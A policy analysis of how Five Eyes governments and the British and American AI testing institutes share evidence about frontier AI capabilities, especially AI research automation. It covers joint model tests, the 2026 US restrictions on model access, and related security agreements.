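In the late 1940s, although Britain and the United States had recently made a standing agreement to share nearly all their intercepts, London did not send Washington its Joint Intelligence Committee papers on the partition of Palestine, because it thought that officials there sympathised with the Jewish side. The Committee writes Britain's most senior intelligence assessments. Byman gives this as an example of how politics shaped the early relationship.

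One likely reason is that readers must interpret an intercept for themselves, while an assessment can support or undermine a policy. A recording of a foreign manager talking about AI agents does little to commit Washington to a position. A paper concluding that AI has doubled the pace of research at an American company could affect the debate over whether to regulate that company.

Assessments may also persuade allies gradually. A former allied official told Byman that American assessments had shaped his or her country's worldview in dozens of small ways over time. An ally that had read two years of reports on AI laboratories would have seen whether earlier forecasts came true and would know how much weight to give a new one. An ally would have no such record if the first classified paper it received on the subject was also the most alarming.

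### The statement of 22 June 2026

In June 2026, officials from all five countries signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a public warning about AI from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. Press accounts differ on who was responsible for it. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* attributed it to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that supervise intelligence agencies, while The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI's threat to cybersecurity* attributed it to the countries' intelligence services.

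The document has six signatories:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
- Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre
- David Imbordino, director of cybersecurity at the NSA
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency

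The NSA's copy, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), has the same six names. So NDTV was wrong and The Record was nearly right, since everyone on the list except Andersen works within a signals intelligence agency. But those five run the parts of their agencies that defend networks. No signatory came from an office that writes intelligence assessments or from the British and American institutes that test AI models.

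The signatories' main claim was that the most advanced AI models would "exceed current industry expectations" and fundamentally transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it, and that adversaries are already using AI to move faster.

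The forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Its timeframe of months could apply to when models will exceed expectations or to when they will have transformed cyber security, which could take much longer. The signatories did not specify whose expectations or how many months they meant. They gave no probability or level of confidence, which an ordinary intelligence assessment would include.

They also gave no evidence. The three pages contain no test result, incident or statistic, and name no AI model or company. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, comes closest to an explanation when it attributes the changing risk to AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". This is more specific, but it is still a conclusion without supporting evidence.

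The omission is understandable in a document for company boards. The signatories wanted executives to patch software faster, replace unsupported systems and prepare for breaches, and they acknowledged that this advice was not new. They may have compared classified evidence before signing, but nothing public shows whether they did, so we can't judge from the statement how well the partners share secret evidence about AI.

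The signatories did not mention AI research automation. They came closest when they warned that the "rapid pace of frontier AI development" could make assumptions about cyber risk out of date within months. They did not explain that pace, which could be due to faster AI research, larger budgets or more computing power. A minister who read the statement would learn that AI was improving quickly, but not that AI itself might be responsible for much of the improvement.

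Earlier in June 2026, US officials had directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had disabled both, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). This made the statement's timing awkward, because the US was warning businesses in its closest partner countries about frontier models while treating access to such models by those countries' citizens as a security risk. The signatories did not mention the directive either.

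### The Sydney communiqué

Two months later, the five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Tony Burke, the Australian minister, hosted Markwayne Mullin of the United States, Shabana Mahmood of Britain, Gary Anandasangaree of Canada and Mark Mitchell of New Zealand, according to Burke's *Transcript* (2026) of a press conference there. These ministers deal mainly with borders, policing and terrorism.

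AI had become more prominent on their agenda. The UK government's summary of the previous year's meeting, *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025), lists four headline topics, none of which is AI or any other technology. Its 2026 summary lists AI and national security as one of five priorities.

The communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has three paragraphs on the subject. The ministers promised to work with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. They also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis, and discussed the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny".

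The last item is the most relevant to research automation. A model's ability to do AI research could well be a reason for closer scrutiny, and if the five governments agreed on that, they would have grounds to share test results on it. But the ministers did not name any of the characteristics they discussed, and other officials could read the phrase as referring to hacking, biological weapons or fraud.

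In the same section, the ministers wrote about AI's possible risks to national security "when used by malicious actors". That phrase covers a criminal who uses a model to write malware, but it doesn't obviously cover a respectable company whose models are speeding up its own research, since nobody there need intend harm. The ministers did not mention research automation in the communiqué, and they cited no evidence about what AI models can do.

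### From cyber risk to AI research

The two documents show that all five governments could agree on a public position about AI while disagreeing about much else. But the June signatories had several advantages that officials writing about research automation would lack.

The signatories specialise in cyber security. They investigate attacks on their countries' networks and can test many claims themselves. If the NSA reports that an AI model has found a way into a widely used program, its partners can run the attack on a copy of the program and may learn within hours whether it works, without relying on the NSA's judgement.

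A claim about research automation has no equivalent test. Suppose GCHQ receives the invented intercept from the American assessment, in which a manager at a foreign laboratory says that agents now choose most of its training experiments. GCHQ's linguists could check the translation, and its analysts could confirm who was speaking and look for other calls that agree, but they would still have to decide what the manager meant. Laboratories run large numbers of small experiments that change a single setting, and software has chosen such settings automatically for years. The call is important if the agents decide which new training methods to try, but it reveals little if they choose only these small experiments. Someone who had run experiments at a leading laboratory would see the ambiguity at once and know which other records to look for.

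No signals agency is publicly known to have comparable expertise in AI research. Their skilled mathematicians and programmers could probably judge whether a model writes good code, but that is only part of the evidence.

The agencies would also find it harder to learn that a forecast about research automation was wrong. They should find out if their forecast about cyberattacks is wrong, because they can watch for attacks. But a laboratory could automate much of its research without any outsider noticing until it released a much better model.

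Acting on the June warning also requires little sacrifice. A company that patches its systems sooner benefits even if AI improves more slowly than the signatories expected, so officials could sign the statement while privately disagreeing about whether "months" meant four or 20. A warning about research automation, by contrast, might come with a request to restrict chip exports or slow a domestic company's work. The more an ally must give up, the more evidence it will want, and the public record of Five Eyes cooperation on AI so far includes only requests that required governments to give up very little.

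Research automation gives thieves more reason to steal a laboratory's methods and models, and the agencies that signed the June warning know how to protect networks. They could tell companies that research logs and internal coding agents need stronger protection without first settling how much AI has sped up research. That advice would not establish that a speedup has happened, but it could be the easiest way to get research automation into a Five Eyes document.

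### Strain in 2025 and 2026

The partnership has also come under political pressure, though the clearest interruption in intelligence sharing affected Ukraine, which is not a member. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended its intelligence support, which shocked NATO allies, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026). The support resumed, but Ukraine and its allies now know that Washington can withdraw it.

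The evidence from inside Five Eyes is weaker and comes mainly from press reports. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence until 2026, allegedly ordered American agencies in 2025 to withhold details of the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations from partners. Late that year, Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they believed American strikes on the boats broke international law. The Atlantic Council reported both cases in September 2026, though its March article had described the Caribbean case only as a possible halt or adjustment. In early 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, reportedly without warning NATO, Gulf or Asian allies.

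These cases involve different motives, and either could lead a government to withhold evidence about AI. In the Caribbean, the partners objected to what Washington would do with their intelligence. Britain might similarly hold back a report on a foreign laboratory if it expected Washington to pass the contents to American companies. In the peace talks, Washington allegedly withheld information about its own diplomacy from partners. It might also withhold findings about an American laboratory while arguing over AI rules at home.

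Dismissals in the American agencies raise a separate problem, because allies need to believe that American analysts can write what they think. Gabbard fired the head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy after the council, which produces the American agencies' joint assessments, published one about Venezuela. The defence secretary removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who had angered the administration with a damage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* lists both cases and adds that the NSA lost its director, deputy director and chief data scientist. The Insider's *The Shallow State*, an opinion article, reports that the NSA director was dismissed after a meeting between President Trump and a far-right activist who had questioned officials' loyalty.

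If an American assessment concluded that research automation was nothing to worry about, an ally that remembered President Trump's "hoax" remark might wonder whether the analysts had felt free to conclude otherwise. An alarming assessment might be more credible, since the analysts would have risked more by writing it, but Washington would also be less likely to share it.

The Atlantic Council argues that allies are responding by becoming more self-reliant. Sweden's parliament has approved the legal changes needed for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency, and Japan is creating a centralised intelligence body. Some Australian experts want a classified audit of where their country depends on Washington. A former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in March that the country should rethink how it cooperates with American intelligence.

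This evidence is suggestive, but distrust of Washington is only one possible explanation. Sweden's reform also reflects lessons from the war in Ukraine, and Japan has long had weak espionage laws. Experts have called for an audit, but it may never happen. Building independent intelligence collection would be very expensive for a country as dependent as Australia.

A more independent ally, with its own sources and AI specialists, could check American claims about research automation instead of taking them on trust, although it might also see fewer of them.

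### Does technical sharing survive political quarrels?

Several analysts reply that intelligence officers keep working together while their governments argue. The Atlantic Council acknowledged in March that cooperation often continues quietly through diplomatic and trade disputes, and its September article found that it appeared to persist at the working level within Five Eyes. The 1956 text lets either side end the agreement at any time by giving notice, and no government has done so.

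History supports this reply. The British and American intelligence relationship survived disagreements over Vietnam, trade and human rights. Canada once paused data sharing with its Five Eyes partners after reports that the NSA had passed on Canadians' personal information. Byman found that cooperation resumed after this rupture and almost all the others he examined. *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*, published by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, makes a similar case about France. French agencies continued to supply critical intelligence on terrorism while American politicians, angry at France over Iraq, were renaming French fries.

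The June statement is also slight evidence that the partnership is not in serious trouble. Officials from all five countries put their names to it a few months after the quarrel over Iran and during the dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's models. Publishing advice together is much easier than sharing secrets, but a partnership in serious trouble might not have done even that.

These examples mostly concern threats that both sides wanted to stop and technical material whose value was obvious to both. An intercept from a Chinese laboratory fits that pattern, and the NSA would probably share it with GCHQ even when relations were poor. An assessment of an American company differs because it would pass through political appointees, affect a domestic argument and reveal commercial secrets. The record of cooperation against terrorists is little help in predicting how officials would handle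 it.

A warning about AI research also loses its value quickly. A long-running effort against a terrorist group loses little if partners take a year or two to repair a broken relationship. But if Anthropic is improving its models as fast as METR estimates, a dispute that held up an assessment for six months could leave an ally reading about models the company had already replaced.

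## The partnership between the British and American AI institutes, 2024 to 2026

An ally does not have to wait for an American assessment if its own scientists can test the same models. The British government founded AISI in 2023, and leading laboratories have let it test models before release since then. In April 2024 AISI formally partnered with the American institute now called CAISI. Both institutes belong to civilian departments and mostly test models that companies provide voluntarily, so few of the rules on releasing intelligence apply. But a company can decline to provide a model, and in 2026 the White House began asking companies to decline.

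### The memorandum of April 2024

The two governments announced their institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding to link them. According to the British government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

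- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- do technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information on all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

The last condition matters most for secret evidence because the institutes rarely own what they test. If a company lends AISI an unreleased model and requires that the results stay in London, the memorandum does not override that requirement.

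The memorandum is almost certainly not legally binding. The British summary is worded as a list of intentions and contains no procedure for settling disputes. Governments often choose a memorandum of understanding to record a plan without creating legal duties. The US Department of Commerce announced in its press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, that the partnership would take effect immediately, but either institute could stop sharing at any time without breaking the law.

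The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported that the governments had modelled the partnership on the one between GCHQ and the NSA. The comparison does not appear in the British summary, the American press release or Donelan's written statement to MPs, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), so it may have been a way of explaining the partnership to journalists. It is a poor guide to the terms, because the published summary of the memorandum does not include the UKUSA agreement's default of sharing without being asked or its duty to tell the partner that something is missing.

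GCHQ and the NSA can promise each other intercepts in advance because they collect the intercepts themselves, whereas the AI institutes depend for their evidence on companies that did not sign the memorandum or any similar agreement.

In October and November 2024, the British and American institutes and Singapore's institute jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had made free to download, on three standard benchmarks, according to NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute. The testers acknowledged that models probably already scored near the maximum on two of the three. They wanted to learn how to run a test together and did not expect to discover anything new about Llama.

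### What the joint tests measured

The institutes also went further than the memorandum promised by testing two models before their public release. Anthropic gave both institutes an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI gave them o1, which it released on 5 December.

The institutes described the Sonnet test in a joint technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they then abbreviated their names. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse. The British institute withheld its biology findings from publication, so the joint report omits them.

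US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their o1 report that AI systems were becoming more useful to AI developers by automating work such as filtering data, running experiments and debugging. They tested AI development partly because measuring this would help people understand AI progress and its risks in general. No other joint British and American test on the public record comes closer to testing research automation.

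The American institute used MLAgentBench, a public set of 13 tasks in which an AI agent must improve a machine learning model. In one, the agent trains a program to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The testers dropped four tasks because the agent would have had to spend much of its time building a first working version, although real research also involves starting from nothing. They gave Sonnet five attempts at each of the remaining nine tasks, with at most 60 messages per attempt.

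They scored each attempt by how much of the gap between a simple starting solution and the best human result the agent closed:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

If the starting program labels 60% of images correctly and the best human entry labels 90%, an agent that reaches 75% closes half the gap and scores 50%. Sonnet averaged 57% over the nine tasks. Its predecessor, released in June, averaged 46% in the detailed results, though the report's summary gives 48% for the best comparison model. The testers did not consider Sonnet's improvement over its predecessor statistically significant.

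The British institute used its own suite of 14 kinds of task, just over half of them adapted from METR's. Two concerned machine learning. In one, the agent had to find the bugs in a training run that was performing much worse than it should, which takes an expert one to two hours. In the other, it had to write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, which takes about six hours. Sonnet succeeded in 10% of its attempts at the debugging task and none at the other, an average of 5%, compared with 66% on ordinary software tasks.

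The American and British governments tested the same model, Sonnet, on machine learning within the same few weeks, and it scored 57% in the American test and 5% in the British one. Both figures are sound, but the American score gave credit for partial improvement, while the British testers counted an attempt as a success only if it earned more than 80% of the available marks. Sonnet's average was above 80% on only one of the nine American tasks, though the two scales do not match exactly. An official who saw only one of the figures might think either that AI was more than halfway to matching the best human engineers or that it could barely help them.

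An ally that receives a score without the method behind it could badly misread the score. Separate tests can also produce honest disagreement, so the two institutes published both results with full descriptions of their methods.

British staff also read some of the records of Sonnet's work, and their notes may be more informative than the 5% because they describe how it approached the problem. On the duplicates task, Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the models they compared it with, but it did not try its programs on a small part of the data first or look for the slow parts. It often skipped the important research habit of running experiments to find out what was wrong, and went straight to a plausible solution.

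### The o1 test and its lessons for an ally

For o1, the American institute doubled the attempts per task to ten and allowed up to 100 messages, but limited each attempt to two hours of running programs. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adapted their software to compensate, and warned that a version better suited to tools might do better. They also tested Sonnet again or reported new figures for it, so the two reports can be compared.

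| Test | Run by | Sonnet, first report | Sonnet, o1 report | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving machine learning models (100% = best human) | US | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| Software engineering (success rate) | UK | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Machine learning tasks (success rate) | UK | 5% | 2% | 2% |

On these figures, o1 was no better than Sonnet at developing AI and was worse at software. But the American testers also recorded the best of each model's ten attempts at each task. By that measure, o1 scored 81% and Sonnet 73%. A laboratory can often do the same by testing ten programs and keeping the one that works best. The average may therefore understate what a model could contribute to a laboratory with plenty of computing power.

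The American scores also changed between the two reports. On the eight tasks that appear in the detailed results of both, Sonnet's average fell from 58% to 49% and its predecessor's from 44% to 30%, although neither model had changed. The largest drop was on a task in which the agent has to make a language model produce text faster, arguably the task closest to everyday work at an AI company. The older Sonnet scored 47% on it in the first report and 3% in the second.

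The two-hour limit may explain some of this, since an attempt in the first test could last ten hours. Chance probably explains some too, because the first score on the speed task had a standard error of 22 percentage points. An ally that received test results in October and December could have mistaken a change in the settings for a change in the technology. To prevent that, the sender would have to share the time limits, the number of attempts and the software around the model along with the score.

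Experts from the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the hacking tests on o1 and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model could do in actual operations. This is the clearest known case of intelligence staff contributing to an institute's published test. The test report mentions no comparable review of the AI development tasks.

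The results are now out of date. Hardly any of the tasks would take an expert longer than six hours, and AISI's later figures show that models improved quickly on such work. A similar exercise today would need tasks that last for days or weeks, and the institutes would need access to the model for much longer. Even in 2024, the institutes said that their time was limited and that longer tests with more resources would give firmer conclusions. They also recommended observing how people use AI in real software work, which would require evidence from inside companies.

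### After both institutes changed their names

The British institute (AISI) replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one took its present name, CAISI, in June. The two continued to cooperate. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work that each institute had done with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. AISI credited the companies with giving it "in-depth model access", including software tools and details of safeguards that they had not made public.

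The partnership is a useful precedent because both governments learned things about the inside of AI companies that an ordinary customer could not. But the information concerned how the companies protect their models from misuse, and companies ask for help with that because they benefit from it. A company gains much less by showing two governments how much of its research AI has taken over.

The institutes do not appear to have published another joint test of AI development since their test of o1. Each has built up its own agreements with companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

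Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes at the same time, covering different work. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company describes joint research with CAISI on probing AI systems for unexpected behaviour, including shared datasets and procedures. Its work with AISI covers ways of testing high-risk abilities and safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. If each institute can share results only as its contracts allow, the terms of these agreements matter more than the 2024 memorandum. Companies and institutes have mostly kept those terms private.

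### Thurnherr's three tiers

Sharing also becomes harder as the number of partners grows. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members committed to share research and test results "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), a paper written at King's College London, proposes a way to decide what is appropriate. It sorts information that would be useful to share into three tiers, based on whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security and whether the information contains a company's secrets.

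| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray Area" | Test results shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, algorithmic secrets | Keep from the network for now, and perhaps share with a trusted ally |

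Under Thurnherr's proposal, a model's release alone can move a test result from one tier to another. If AISI learned that an unreleased model could do a week of research unaided, it would keep that result from the network. Once the company released the model, AISI could consider sharing the result. Thurnherr argues that a leak before release could help the company's competitors, give rival states an advantage and make companies unwilling to cooperate.

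The scheme suits most products, but it would hinder a warning about research automation. The gap between public and unreleased models matters most to a doubtful ally, and the network would learn of it only after it had partly closed. Records of how a laboratory does its research would also be hard to share, because "extensive development process knowledge" is in the same tier as the model weights.

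A forecast that AI research will speed up falls in the more permissive "Gray Area". Like American tearlines, the scheme makes it easier to share a conclusion than the evidence for it.

Thurnherr says almost nothing about what Britain and the United States should share with each other. High Trust information "might still be useful to share bilaterally with specific trusted allies", but the paper gives no criteria for choosing the allies or the information. It does make one strong argument for letting two institutes see the same model. Thurnherr warns that if institutes avoid all duplication, they risk a research "monoculture" in which nobody catches a mistake. Duplication can reveal differences such as the 57% and 5% for Sonnet.

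Thurnherr also assumed that both institutes had privileged access because there were frontier companies in their jurisdictions, and thought this might change. It did change, at least for Britain. When the partnership came under strain in 2026, every model in dispute belonged to an American company.

### Washington restricts access, June to August 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two products used the same underlying model, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and given Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group.

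According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both products for all customers instead of sorting its users by nationality. Officials were concerned that there might be a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

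The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and had signed the 2024 memorandum, issued the order. The firm mentions no exception for allied governments, so the order appears to have covered AISI's British scientists. The memorandum did not protect them, because the partners had agreed to share information only as national law allowed.

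The government relaxed the order within about two weeks, starting with Americans. By 27 June it had allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

Citing security concerns, the White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

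In August CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could join the schemes that gave selected partners access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. By the end of the summer, an American company that wanted to share its best model with a foreign institute had good reason to ask Washington first.

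### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI was not one of them. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

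The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Both statements are consistent with CNBC's account that the government approved the list, and neither is a refusal to work with AISI.

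In a letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

This defence is reasonable if AISI wants to know what the best models can do, since companies tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another. It is weaker for research automation, which depends on how each company works, so a test of Astra cannot show how much of Anthropic's research Claude is doing.

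On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met President Trump in New York, during a trip on which he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety.

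An American official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It also felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies".

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find, and each new tester slightly raises the risk that the model will be stolen. But Britain needs to protect its systems too, and a British tester that finds a flaw in a widely used program can help American defenders as well as British ones. A review of a few days would do Britain little harm, but one that lasted until the release would leave AISI with no early warning.

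The argument barely applies to research automation, because no American system needs repair before a British scientist measures how well a model debugs a training run. But the request covered whole models, so AISI would have lost its tests of both AI research and hacking. The claim that American companies' models belong first to the American government would apply to any subject, including research automation.

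The official also told Politico that going first had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested Astra before its release. That is consistent with the official's account if American testers had already finished with Astra. Otherwise, either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the administration had not applied it to every model.

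The British government replied mildly. In a statement carried by Business Standard, it called Britain "a world leader in AI security" and said that AISI still worked closely with the US government and both companies. It added that AI's risks "do not stop at national borders". British officials played down the likely effect. They did not publicly ask for the request to be withdrawn or invoke the 2024 memorandum, which offered little basis for an objection.

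That month, METR's staff were inside Anthropic studying data on its unreleased models, while an allied government's scientists could not test one of the company's finished products.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would let American developers share models with AISI before release. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

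Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the outcome in a speech in London the following day. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that he described working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the outcome, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

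In the same speech, Narayan announced that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and that officials were working to fix them faster. The White House had given this kind of work as its reason for going first.

Narayan told Bloomberg that a country depending on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any such arrangement would last. He was nonetheless "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Neither government is known to have published a written agreement on this access, so it seems to rest on conversations between officials and voluntary deals with companies.

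The Indian Express reported that AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not list the other models, and it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so it is hard to say how much the reversal restored.

The public part of the episode lasted less than three weeks, and the partnership recovered, as intelligence partnerships usually have. It recovered because ministers and executives argued for it, and the memorandum seems to have played no visible part. Britain also had an unusually strong case because it has close ties with every major laboratory and, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government testing body in the world. Japan or Canada would have had less to offer.

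### What the partnership can carry

The institutes can use the partnership to share test results on models that companies lend them. For this kind of evidence, it works better than any intelligence channel, because the ally can repeat the test instead of reading about it.

In a hypothetical case, CAISI runs an unclassified test in which Company A's unreleased model completes seven of ten research tasks, and the company agrees to let AISI see the result. AISI could then ask Company A for the same model and test it on ten of its own tasks. If the model completed six, British ministers would have a finding that did not depend on American judgement. If it completed one, the two institutes could compare their settings and work out why, as they could have done with the 57% and 5% figures. A Japanese official reading a tearline could neither test the model nor compare settings.

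The result would still be narrower than the claim ministers care about. It would show that a model can do research tasks, but not that Company A has handed over 40% of its research to AI agents or that its research is moving faster.

The partnership has no published provision for classified material. If the NSA ran a classified test, it could send the result to GCHQ, but many of AISI's scientists may not have the clearances needed to see it. GCHQ could not share the result with those who don't.

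### May either institute share evidence from inside a laboratory?

If Anthropic gave CAISI the records behind its estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, the 2024 memorandum would neither forbid nor require CAISI to pass them to AISI, since it leaves the matter to law and contracts. The Trade Secrets Act would apply, as it would to Company A's figures, and CAISI's agreement with Anthropic would probably include its own promise of confidentiality. In practice, CAISI would therefore need Anthropic's consent.

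The same would probably be true in the other direction. AISI is part of a government department and would owe Anthropic a duty of confidence under British law, on top of any duties in its contract. It also has a strong reason to keep its word, because it cannot compel an American company to show it anything. Thurnherr lists the loss of companies' trust as a main risk of sharing too much. That risk is greater for AISI than for an institute whose government can pass laws that bind the company at home.

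It is unclear whether either institute has classified evidence of AI research automation to share. The agreements that the companies and institutes have described cover tests of models and their safeguards, and the known exchanges of inside information concern security. The terms that CAISI renegotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 might go further, but they are not public.

A company could avoid most of the legal difficulty by giving the same records to both institutes, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their safeguards. Each institute would then hold the records under its own agreement, and their scientists could discuss them if both agreements allowed it. A company worried about leaks could let British and American staff read the records at its offices without taking copies, and AISI would learn more from an afternoon with research logs than from another benchmark score.

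This would work only if the company saw a reason to do it. The reasons would be weaker than for safeguards, since the records could help a competitor and might lead to regulation. After September 2026, the company would also want to know that the White House did not object. Evidence of research automation at an American company could be politically unwelcome in Washington, and officials who had asked to see every new model first would probably ask to see this evidence first too.

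## Bilateral technology agreements: AUKUS, the Technology Prosperity Deal and AI memoranda

The British and American AI institutes can compare test results but have no published way to exchange secrets. Defence ministries routinely exchange secrets under agreements about weapons and military technology. A newer group of agreements, most signed since 2024, lists the capabilities of AI models as a subject for cooperation. Sharing classified evidence of AI research automation would require an agreement that covers both AI capabilities and the exchange of secrets. The closest so far is a partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026.

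### General security agreements

The United States has general security agreements with Britain, Australia, Japan and other countries, which bind the parties to protect shared secrets. They also settle practical matters, such as which Japanese marking corresponds to the American "Secret". But they do not oblige any government to share information, so Japan cannot use its agreement to demand an American assessment.

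These agreements rarely name particular technologies, so they can cover new subjects such as AI. But many of the American ones are called General Security of Military Information Agreements, and the 2007 agreement with Japan covers defence-related information. Such agreements would easily cover a finding about a foreign army's AI laboratory, but might not cover a Commerce Department finding about a company in California unless officials were willing to call it a defence matter.

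Governments can use even a binding agreement as leverage in other disputes. In August 2019 South Korea announced that it would end its military information agreement with Japan, during a dispute over export controls and wartime forced labour. It reversed the decision in November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed.

### AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Pillar I is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers six other fields, including autonomy and AI, with "a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", according to the Australian Department of Defence.

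The AUKUS partners have exchanged AI models. In April 2023, at an airfield in southern England, they flew drones on a surveillance mission using AI they had developed together. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that they swapped models between the three countries' aircraft and retrained some of the models in flight. According to the UK Government, AI-enabled drones in a later trial helped a human operator find and disable targets on the ground. An American defence official told GPS World that the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models, algorithms and platforms, whereas each had previously built separate models for its own aircraft.

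An ally that receives a model in this way can check it thoroughly. If a British model on an Australian drone repeatedly fails to detect tanks, the Australians will find out the same day. These models, however, recognise objects on a battlefield. The partners are not publicly known to have exchanged any evidence about AI doing AI research, and such evidence would fit poorly with near-term warfighting.

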